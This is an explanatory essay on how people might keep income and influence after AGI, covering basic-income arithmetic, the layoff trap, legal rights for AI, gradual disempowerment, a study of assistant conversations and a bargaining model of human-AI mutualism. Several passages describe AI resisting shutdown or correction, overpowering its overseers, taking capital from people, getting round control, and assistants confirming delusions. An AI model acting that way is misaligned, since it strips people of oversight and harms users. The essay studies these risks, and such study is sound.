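The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) put world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. Paying each of the world's 8.2 billion people $1,000 a month would cost about $98 trillion a year, or 78% of that output. Paying them $10 a day would cost about $30 trillion a year, or 24%. Even dividing world output equally would give each person only about $1,280 a month, with nothing left for investment or public services.

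These figures overstate the burden in two ways. First, a dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. If the aim is to let everyone buy what $1,000 buys in the United States, the cost is better compared with world output adjusted for local prices, which the IMF put at $222.8 trillion. The shares then fall to 44% and 13%. Second, many people would pay for their own basic income through taxes. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax adds to the scheme's cost but is no worse off.

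The growth needed to afford the payments depends on how much the world is willing to spend. The table below assumes it spends a tenth of its output, measured at market exchange rates, and that prices and population stay the same. The lowest growth rate, 3%, is close to the IMF's October forecasts of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The two higher rates represent an economy that AI has sped up.

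| Payment per person | World output needed | Multiple of 2026 output | Years at 3% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month | $984 trillion | 7.8 | 69 | 22 | 8 |
| $10 a day | $299 trillion | 2.4 | 29 | 9 | 3 |

If the world were willing to spend a fifth instead, the waits at 3% growth would drop to 46 years for the larger payment and 6 years for the smaller. Arithmetically, at least, the smaller payment is within reach without AGI. The larger one would take most of a lifetime unless AI makes the economy grow several times faster than it does now.

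Growth makes the payment affordable only if the payment grows more slowly than output. At $1,000 a month, each person would receive 78% of average output per head today, but only 10% once the economy had grown 7.8-fold. Most people in the world would still be much richer than they are now, so the payment could meet the pre-AI baseline on income. If governments instead raised the payment in line with output, it would always cost 78% of output.

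A global floor also needs money to cross borders. The same Khaleej Times report cites an IMF estimate that 32 countries now account for 95% of the world's growth. If AI income is as concentrated, people in most other countries will depend on foreign taxpayers whose elections they can't vote in.

### The layoff trap

Companies might also automate so quickly that they damage the economy that has to pay for all this. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how this could happen even if every company saw the damage coming. Workers are also customers, so a company that lays people off reduces its rivals' sales as well as its own.

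In this example, which uses illustrative figures from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas scaled to a wage of $100, seven identical companies sell to the same public. AI does a job for $30, so replacing a worker saves $70. The worker makes up $30 of her lost pay through a new job or benefits, which leaves her $70 short. She used to spend half her income on the seven companies' products, so their sales fall by $35. The company that laid her off loses only $5 of that, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

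Some jobs are easier to automate than others. In the example, the cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. A company acting alone automates until this cost reaches $65, which is its $70 saving minus the $5 it loses in sales, and so replaces 65% of its workers. If all seven companies decided together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%. The gap between the two shares is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where ℓ is the sales lost per automated job, N is the number of companies, and k measures how steeply the cost of automating rises. The gap is zero for a monopolist, which would bear the whole loss itself, and widens as the number of competitors grows.

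Both companies and workers in the example lose from the extra automation. For each original job, the companies' profit rises by about $6.10 if they stop at 35% automation, but by only about $1.60 if they go on to 65%. Workers' income per original job falls from $100 to $75.50 at 35% and to $54.50 at 65%.

The companies can't easily solve this problem by bargaining. Each one does best by automating 65% of its jobs whatever the others do, so it would gain by breaking a promise to hold back even if the others kept theirs. If three of the seven formed a pact and kept it, they would still automate 55%, since they would ignore the harm to the four outside. Companies also can't see exactly how much work a rival has automated, and they can't undo it afterwards. Bargaining between a company and its own staff does little better, because most of the damage falls on other companies. A union could win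 severance pay, which would give laid-off workers more to spend, but it has no reason to bargain over a rival's sales.

Most of the popular remedies fail in the model. A basic income raises spending by the same amount whether or not a company automates, so it doesn't change the decision to automate. A tax on profits takes the same percentage whatever the company does, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining helps because laid-off workers who find good jobs keep spending, and the gap would close if they recovered all their pay. Giving workers a share of the profits also narrows the gap, but no company would do it voluntarily, because each dollar it gave away would bring back about 7 cents in extra sales.

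The one complete remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the harm that job's automation does to other companies, which is $30 in the example. Each company then automates until its costs reach $35 and stops at 35%, the level all seven would have chosen together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would shrink the problem and let the tax fall over time.

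Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's result depends on money leaving the companies' market when it passes from workers to owners. They test this by letting owners spend some of their profits on the same products, and with the figures above, each company would still automate 61% of its jobs if owners spent half. The model has other gaps that are harder to judge. It covers one industry at one moment, so it leaves out new jobs that might appear later. It also measures income in money, which they acknowledge understates what people gain when more productive AI makes goods cheaper. They claim to have found a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

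Under this model, basic income and capital taxes can still divide the proceeds of automation more fairly, which is what Growiec and colleagues assess, but they can't make companies automate more slowly. The trap also applies mainly during the transition, because companies no longer depend on workers' spending once wages are a tiny part of all income.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

Hanson's argument requires AI systems that can live under the law, but today they have no legal standing. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving them the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, for the sake of human safety rather than AI welfare. An AI without these rights can't keep what it earns or hold anyone to a promise. If its goals differ from those of the people who run it, its best option may be to overpower them before they shut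 it down, and the best option for people who expect this is to shut it down first. If AI systems had these rights, they could make many small trades with people, and each side would have more to lose by starting a fight.

A court that enforces a contract has to know who signed it. AI systems can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so it may be impossible to say which of them made a promise or caused an accident. To solve this, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", a new kind of company that people would own and AI would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Each of its legal acts would need a secure digital certificate, which an AI manager could share with other AI systems in limited ways.

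The certificate would let a court trace every act to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to become responsible parties in their own right. An AI needs computing power and money to achieve any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Its managers would therefore be careful about which systems they trusted with the certificate, and careless A-corps would go bankrupt. An A-corp that injured someone would have to pay damages, leaving less for its own goals, so its managers would have a reason to obey the law even if they cared nothing for it.

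Human ownership is the most useful part of this plan for people who need an income, because an A-corp could earn money without any human work and still owe its profits to people. The plan doesn't specify which people, so it would need something like universal basic capital to spread the shares.

The case for trade weakens as AI becomes more capable, and it fails for the most capable systems. Trade prevents conflict only while an AI gains more from trading with people than from taking what they have. As human work becomes cheaper to replace, the gains from trade shrink, but the land and energy that people use stay valuable. Legal damages also deter a company only if somebody can collect them. An AI that needed nothing from people and could resist any enforcement would have no selfish reason to respect its contracts with them.

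### Whether owners would keep what they own

Millidge, who spoke about competition among AIs at the San Diego workshop, doubts in an essay on capital ownership that owning capital would protect people. They could lose their position without anyone breaking the law. Suppose a woman owns 1% of an AI company, and her stake falls to 0.1% because the company sells new shares to pay for data centres. If the new shares sold at a fair price, she has lost no money, but she has lost nine-tenths of her say in how the company is run. If insiders bought them cheaply, she has lost money too.

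AI systems could also come to own more capital than people do. Growiec and colleagues describe a future in which AI controls its own income, perhaps because competition pushes companies to hand over more and more decisions to it, or because the law gives it property rights. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and spend part of the returns, so their holdings grow by 5% a year. AI systems own the other 1% and reinvest everything, so their holdings grow by 20% a year. The AI systems would own more than half of all capital after about 35 years.

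People would be more than five times as rich by then, so they could be outgrown without being poor. But AI systems could outbid them for land and energy, which is the exception Smith made to his case for high wages. Growiec and colleagues add that a conflict over resources could end with AI taking all the capital. AI would then decide human incomes, which could be zero.

Trammell and Patel worry more about inequality between people. Each person has one brain, but a family can accumulate and pass on unlimited capital. When wages no longer matter, people who start with nothing have no way to catch up. According to Growiec and colleagues, Trammell and Patel argue that if automation is widespread, high taxes on capital may be the only way to reduce inequality. But capital moves easily between countries, so governments would need to cooperate to collect the taxes.

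Defenders of Hanson's view reply that secure property also serves the powerful. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that without law, the strongest coalition in any group of agents, human or not, takes what it wants, and everyone suffers from constant fighting. Law ends this because a very large group commits in advance to defend whoever is attacked. An AI that wanted to rob people would have to persuade a majority of the powerful to join it, and any of those it approached could report it. A successful robbery would also set a precedent that made a second easier to organise, and some of the first robbers might be victims of the second.

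On this argument, people could be completely powerless and still be safe, as long as there were many powerful AI systems with reason to fear one another. The post says this protection would fail if one AI were stronger than everyone else combined, because it would not need the law. The protection could also fail if a handful of systems dominated, because they could conspire more easily than millions could, or if an obvious line separated humans from AI systems, because the systems could then take property only from humans without worrying that any of them would be next. The post therefore recommends a wide variety of AI systems, including some that are partly human, and warns against separate laws for people and machines.

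That warning is a problem for most schemes to redistribute the income from AI, because they draw this line between people and machines, for example by paying a basic income only to people or issuing shares that only people may hold. Ordinary property is safer by this reasoning, because a court ruling that let someone seize a pensioner's shares would also threaten every AI-run company that owned shares. But most people lack such property, and would depend on payments that a government could cut without affecting anyone's property rights.

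## The view that people lose influence once they are not needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies have served people largely because they couldn't function without them. If so, people could lose their influence once AI can replace them, even if no AI system rebelled and no dictator seized power. People who live on government payments would then need some other reason to expect the payments to continue. The paper came out six months before the first Post-AGI workshop, and all four of the workshop's organisers worked on it.

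### Controls and reliance

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's institutions serve people fairly well but aren't guaranteed to keep doing so. People have some explicit control over them through voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also rely on people's work and thought, which gives them a reason to look after people even when nobody is making demands. A town can vote out a mayor who neglects the water supply, but the mayor also needs engineers to run the pumps and residents healthy enough to work and pay their bills. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

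Automation directly removes the reliance on people, and this also weakens their explicit controls. Strikes lose their force, and so do boycotts, because most shoppers get their money from wages that automation would take away. Elections also depend partly on the government needing people, since officials, police and taxpayers may stop cooperating if it ignores the result. A government that could run the country without them would have less reason to worry about this.

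Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that governments have done terrible things to people they relied on, but argue that this reliance limited the harm, because a society that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. With enough automation, a society might fail to meet those needs without collapsing.

### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for people's work. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how the two are connected. A customer has money because somebody wants her work, and she can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want that money.

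Suppose AI takes over accounting. Millions of accountants now have less to spend on coffee, while AI companies have more to spend and want land and electricity. Coffee farmers find that they can earn more by leasing their fields for solar panels, so the price of coffee goes up. People end up with less coffee, though nobody decided that they should. Expectations speed up the process. Students who think AI will soon do accounting don't train for it, so firms can't find accountants and have to use AI.

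People can lose influence in this way even if wages don't fall. In Restrepo's model, wages hold steady while the share of income that comes from work shrinks towards zero, so people's share of spending shrinks too unless they own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people could no longer afford necessities. Rapid growth could hide relative disempowerment for years.

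### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and art as things that spread from person to person and compete for followers. Many harmful ideas spread well, but they have always needed living people to carry them, so a sect that forbade its members to eat would not last long.

AI could preserve and spread ideas without people. Suppose a media company uses AI to write a thousand versions of a story and keeps the one that holds readers' attention longest, which says that their neighbours are plotting against them. Other AI systems summarise the story, recommend it and learn from it, and the next generation of models repeats it. The idea could then survive even if it ruined everyone who believed it. Teachers and editors could still argue against it, but AI could produce new versions faster than they could answer them.

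Something similar has already happened on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became moody and hostile and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out the same character in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. They add that it did little harm and that AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it, which suggests that explicit controls on culture still work.

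Human culture could also flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

### The state

States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Suppose a government comes to get most of its revenue from AI companies. Educating children no longer pays for itself in later taxes, so the government cuts school budgets when money is short. Parents march on the capital in protest. In the past, the government would have worried that police officers with children of their own might refuse to disperse the crowd. If machines do the policing, it has one less reason to give in.

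The parents can still vote at the next election. But by then both main parties use AI to draft their budgets, and few people in either party understand the drafts well enough to write an alternative. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income from resources such as oil and so depends little on taxing its citizens' work.

### How the losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence the economy, culture and the state have on one another can work against people as easily as it can protect them. The state can regulate companies that stop serving people, for example, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company that gains from replacing workers has the same reason to lobby against laws that would stop it, and it has more money for lobbying after each round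 of automation.

Using one institution to correct another can also move the problem instead of solving it. A basic income would replace lost wages, but it would make citizens depend on the state just as it stopped needing them. A law against AI propaganda would give the government more power over what citizens hear. More referendums would give citizens more power over the government, but would also give more influence to anyone who could use AI to sway them.

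*Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how people might begin to lose influence without anyone plotting it. A financial firm adopts AI traders and does better than its rivals, so its rivals adopt AI too. Politicians use AI advisers because they help win elections. Years later, a company's share price plummets because its board overruled an AI that had the better strategy. Each decision to use AI makes sense to the people who make it, and those who hold back lose money or office to those who don't. Countries face the same pressure. If some limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may be the ones where citizens have the least influence.

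Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent, because people would need influence to win influence back. In the worst case, people could no longer get the resources they need to survive. The researchers propose several lines of research but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem could be very important but is very uncertain about how likely it is.

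### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument about the incentives of whoever controls AI. They expect automation to start with companies' most junior employees and move up. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The company stops hiring junior employees, then lays off the ones it has. Each time a better system comes out, the company does the same one level up. In a few companies, the board eventually concludes that AI would do better than the chief executive.

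Companies and states that earn their money this way would gain little from educating people, paying them well or keeping them healthy. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of some oil-rich countries. In an earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago writes that AGI is more like coal or oil than the plough, because only very wealthy organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later included in the series, adds that AGI would make those already in power more effective and harder to displace.

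The two arguments differ most over what happens to the owners of AI. In the intelligence curse argument, the owners get what they want, and everyone else suffers because the owners no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could also lose control as they hand over decisions to systems they can't follow.

Suppose everyone held an equal share in every AI company. The curse would largely end, because the people who controlled AI would be the same people who needed looking after. Drago and Laine therefore put much of their hope in spreading AI widely. They want developers to build tools that make people more productive and, later, AI that answers to individual users. They also want to make institutions more democratic and to protect the world against AI catastrophes without concentrating power. But even if everyone held equal shares, the companies would still compete, and a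 company that let AI make its decisions could still beat one that waited for its shareholders to vote.

The curse also depends on the owners' motives. Owners with no selfish reason to help people don't necessarily have a reason to harm them, and in a rich enough economy it would cost them very little to keep everyone comfortable. But people would then rely on the owners' generosity, which could end.

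### Evidence from conversations with an AI assistant

A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has since provided some evidence about individuals, drawn from 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when the study came out.

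The researchers had AI read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test against human raters, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of theirs, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered if she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying she regretted following the AI's advice.

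| Type of harm | What happens in a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

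These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users asked the AI what to write to a partner or relative, sent the message and regretted it. A typical comment was "it wasn't me". Most of those who had come to believe in a conspiracy showed no regret, because they still believed in it.

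The researchers examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the AI changed, its users changed, or only the kind of user who leaves a rating changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the idea that people may give up control willingly, although users may have approved because the advice was good.

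A society could do well by these measures even if its people lost all political power. By the study's definition, a prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her own values is empowered within it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about whether she can get out. The study covers one company's product, looks at each conversation separately, and doesn't compare the AI's influence with other influences, such as friends or newspapers. It also doesn't measure how much institutions rely on people.

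Sharma and colleagues suggest, but don't test, a way the two kinds of disempowerment might connect. Before AI replaces people outright, people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If those who work with AI let it make their value judgements, more and more of the work that shapes society could reflect values that nobody holds.

### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these scenarios hardly resist. Jedlička points out that the feedback described by Kulveit and colleagues only makes matters worse, whereas new technology has often provoked people to organise against it. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to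 demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

He also argues that the prediction could defeat itself, because a warning that AI will leave people powerless could frighten them into preventing it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of AGI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. He also doubts that the European Union, China and the United States would all lose control in the same way, because their institutions are so different.

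Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that disempowerment could proceed quietly for a long time before any revolt began. He doesn't specify when resistance would succeed, and the argument he criticises requires only that it fail. Kulveit and colleagues had already suggested that it might fail because a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it early. The Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing for the next few years, when most employers will still need their workers, and less convincing after AGI.

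### Whether aligned AI could defend people

Some critics think AI could solve the problem if it were properly aligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so letting aligned AI make decisions could be very good for them, and refusing could be a grave mistake. If each person had a capable AI representative, it could warn them that they were losing influence and bargain on their behalf.

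Kulveit and colleagues include AI representatives among the ideas worth developing, but they don't think aligning each system separately would be enough. Society could drift away from what people want even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. A tenant's AI might be loyal to her, but the landlord's AI would be just as loyal to him, and hers could do only so much if she had nothing to bargain with. Good advice also doesn't remove the pressure to compete. In the layoff trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, an honest adviser would tell each company that automation was hurting them all, but still recommend more of it because the others wouldn't stop.

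AI representatives might help people escape such traps by negotiating agreements among millions of parties and checking that everyone kept them. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* could not easily tell whether Kulveit and colleagues doubt that everyone would get a representative or think that people would lose influence even if everyone had one. If the problem is access, a government could provide representatives as it provides public defenders. If people would lose influence even with representatives, they would need them early, while they still had wages and votes to bargain with. A government that felt threatened could also forbid the representatives to advise citizens on how to replace it.

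### Whether voters could stop it in time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge. Voters in democracies still have power and could use it to tax AI companies, require human judges or forbid AI systems to own property. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene and recommend several such measures, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country without the rule gains an advantage over those that have it.

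Voters may also see little reason to act early on, when AI is bringing them lower crime and better public services. Even a clear warning might not be enough. Governments have had detailed scientific reports on climate change for decades and still haven't agreed on sufficient action.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that keep reacting to visible crises and let AI make more and more of their decisions. In the simulation, people lose the ability to take back control after 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and after 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions. The institutions are imaginary, so these results illustrate the worry but don't confirm it. An extra decade would give voters two or three more elections in which to try measures the simulation leaves out.

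Elections could continue after they had stopped deciding much, just as the British government still acts in the name of a king who makes hardly any of its decisions. The king lives very well, which shows that a person can lose power and remain comfortable. But Parliament has only one royal family to support, and it could vote to end that support.

### The premise that matters most

The argument depends above all on the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they rely on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state's dependence on its citizens may do even more than elections to keep it serving them, but they support this with historical examples rather than a measurement. If they are wrong, voters could still make governments and companies serve them even after AI had taken every job.

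The best test of this argument would be a democracy that had largely stopped needing its citizens' work, where AI companies provided most of the government's revenue and machines did most of the policing. If the government kept passing and enforcing laws that most voters wanted and the AI companies opposed, such as higher taxes on those companies, that would be strong evidence against the argument. If voters kept losing such fights when they used to win them, that would be evidence for it.

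Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. The first two would mainly measure how far institutions had stopped relying on people. Researchers would also have to track how often people still got their way. They would need to do this for more than a few years, because officials who had spent their careers answering to voters might keep doing so for a while out of habit.

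## The view that only AI that cares about people can keep the balance

If institutions serve people mainly because they depend on human work, they will need another reason to do so once AI can do that work. Some researchers think the only reliable reason would be that the AI itself cares about people. They doubt that trade or law could hold a far more capable AI to an arrangement it didn't want to keep.

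### Two proposals for AI that cares

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks technology companies are wrong to try to keep AI submissive. In an August 2025 talk in Las Vegas, reported in Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he said that systems much smarter than people would get round any such control. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, so he wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. He admitted he didn't know how. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers still have no reliable method.

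A capable AI might also rewrite its own code and delete the instinct to care for people. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports Hinton's answer, given at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026. A mother whose baby cries at night may wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI that cared about people would want to keep caring for the same reason. If Hinton is right, an AI's care for people could last, but developers would still have to create it.

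The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, said at the Las Vegas conference that his comparison of AI to a mother and people to her baby was the wrong one, because nobody should have to give up their dignity. In that comparison, AI would make decisions for people, as even a loving mother does when she sets her baby's bedtime.

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) proposes instead that machines defer to people. Developers usually give a machine a fixed objective. Russell thinks people can't write down everything they care about, so a very capable machine could do great harm by pursuing exactly what they wrote. He wants machines to pursue what people actually want while staying unsure what that is. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he adds that people's behavior should be a machine's main evidence of what they want.

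This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a machine is about to book a holiday that is equally likely to be worth $100 to its owner or to leave her $100 worse off. If it books without asking, the expected value is zero. If it shows her the plan first, she will switch it off if the holiday is a bad one and let it go ahead if it is a good one, so the expected value is $50. If the machine were certain she would love the holiday, asking her would not raise the expected value.

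The example assumes that she knows what is good for her. Russell acknowledges that people often act against their own preferences, and that a machine could gradually change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He is also pessimistic about enforcement, since someone who wanted power could remove the safeguards and deploy a dangerous system.

Hinton's AI might overrule people for their own good, while Russell's would usually defer to them. Both proposals rely on the AI's goals to keep people safe. Neither rules out that trade or law could keep people just as safe.

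### How a peaceful deal can leave people worse off

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to try to rule out a hoped-for outcome, in which people and AI both do well because they need each other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners mutualism. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026.

He starts from the fact that bargaining under threat can leave someone worse off than before. Suppose a shopkeeper earns $1,000 a week until a gang moves into her street. The gang could smash up her shop, which would cut her earnings to $500, so she agrees to pay it $400 a week. Nobody gets hurt, and both sides prefer the deal to a fight, but she is $400 a week worse off than before the gang arrived. The $1,000 is her baseline, and the $500 is her disagreement point, meaning what she would have if bargaining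 failed. She may have to accept a deal that leaves her below her baseline, as long as it doesn't leave her below her disagreement point.

AI wouldn't have to threaten people to get them to accept a poor deal. If people and AI stopped cooperating, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, and people would accept one to avoid that.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that AI systems with legal rights would rather trade with people than fight them. A reader objected that what he called negotiation could amount to extortion. Barnett replied that AI would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if it had never existed, even if they didn't get everything they wanted. Mohseni's model helps identify when that would be true.

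### The parts of the model

In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productively they use resources, so each addition to their share helps them less than the one before.

Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so the baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI makes people more productive. If it raises s to 5, people need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, because 5 × 1/5 = 1.

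The AI has a goal of its own, which could be anything from curing diseases to making paper clips. Its capability, κ, is how much of that goal it achieves per unit of resources when people cooperate. People can cooperate only if they receive enough resources to sustain human work, institutions and infrastructure. Without their cooperation, the AI achieves a fraction θ of its full output, called its independence. This ranges from 0, where the AI can do nothing without people, to 1, where it does just as well alone.

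Alignment, α, is the weight the AI gives to people's payoff:

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × goal output + α × people's payoff

An AI with α = 0 cares only about its own goal, and an AI with α = 1 cares only about people. "Care" here describes how a system behaves. Mohseni doesn't claim that AI has feelings.

If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of their baseline. The two sides settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points (what each would have without a deal), with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power. Bargaining power includes patience, speed and the ability to make binding promises.

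### Relationships based on exchange

Mohseni distinguishes two bases for a lasting relationship. In an exchange mutualism, people stay above their baseline because the AI needs what they supply, even if it doesn't care about them. In a care mutualism, people stay above their baseline only because the AI cares about them.

Exchange works only if people's help is worth more to the AI than the resources people need. Suppose the AI's full output is 100, s is 5, and the share that sustains human work is no larger than a fifth. An AI with θ = 0.7 would produce 70 alone. If it gave people a quarter of the resources and they cooperated, it would produce 75, and people would have more than the fifth they need. An AI with θ = 0.9 would produce 90 alone, so it would give up at most a tenth, which is less than people need. With these numbers, exchange can keep people above their baseline only while θ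 is below 0.8.

This limit does not depend on how capable the AI is. An AI ten times as capable would produce 750 with people's help and 700 without it, and cooperation would be just as attractive as before. Comparative advantage, which Smith relies on, implies only that people add something to output, but to stay above their baseline they must add more than a fifth. Competition between AI systems for human partners could get people the full value of their help, but at θ = 0.9 that is only a tenth.

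Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose human work needs only 5% of the resources, and people's payoff would fall to half its pre-AI level if bargaining failed. That payoff, about 0.316, is their disagreement point. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer people just enough to match it, which takes 7.6% of the resources. People would then get half their pre-AI payoff, even if the AI could do nothing without them.

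Mohseni checked how often this happens by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal that left both sides above their baselines was possible in 62.3% of them, but exchange alone kept people above their baseline in only 36.8%. He warns that these figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose and aren't probabilities.

People would also have leverage if they could damage the AI's interests. At full independence with s = 5, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output. Being able to destroy 30 units would be enough if the AI's full output were 100, but not if it were 1,000, because the same damage would then be only 3%. Mohseni still recommends preserving people's ability to do such damage, because it is the only leverage they would have left once AI stopped depending on them. He doesn't call such a relationship a mutualism, since the AI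 would be better off without people.

### How much care is enough

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, only its care for people can keep them above their baseline. Mohseni shows that its alignment must be at least κx/(κx + 0.632), where x is the share people need. The numerator, κx, is what the AI gives up by leaving people that share. A more capable AI sacrifices more of its goal, so it has to care about people more.

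| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment if s stays at 5 | Minimum alignment if s grows in step with κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

In the middle column, required alignment approaches 1, which is why Mohseni concludes that very capable AI would have to be almost perfectly aligned. In the last column, AI also makes people more productive as it improves. When κ is 100, s is 500, and people need only a five-hundredth of the resources. The AI gives up no more of its goal than it did at the start, so it doesn't have to care about people more than it did then.

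The last column is the best case for the common argument that, with growth, supporting people will take only a small share of resources. Mohseni agrees that growth can reduce how much alignment is needed, but not that it removes the need. An AI with no care for people would still lose something by giving them even a five-hundredth of the resources.

Mohseni's strong conclusion therefore requires what he calls insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from extra resources must grow without limit compared with what people would get from them at their baseline. For example, an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another power station. Mohseni supports the premise by noting that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. But developers might be able to build systems with limited goals, such as looking after a single museum,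 and people might come to need very little.

In his calculations, when the AI is highly independent, has strong bargaining power and can inflict heavy losses on people, the median required alignment is 0.98 if the AI's goals become more valuable as capability grows and 0.51 if they don't.

These numbers also depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so nobody could test a real AI and report that its alignment is 0.97. Even a perfect test would have to find out what the AI cares about. Suppose α is 0.9, but the AI has learned to care about how satisfied people say they are, which tracks their real welfare only half as closely as it should. By Mohseni's formula, it behaves like an AI with an α of about 0.82.

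If people value the power to correct AI, the AI must care about them to some degree even when its goals are limited. Correction gets in the way of the AI's goal, so the AI has a reason to resist. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, and the AI has all the bargaining power and would fully achieve its goal if it were never corrected. It then accepts oversight that corrects it a fifth of the time only if its α is at least 0.29, and oversight that always corrects it only if its α is at least 0.67. So the more effective the oversight, the more the AI must care about people to accept it. Russell hopes to avoid this conflict by building machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences.

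### Promises from a growing power

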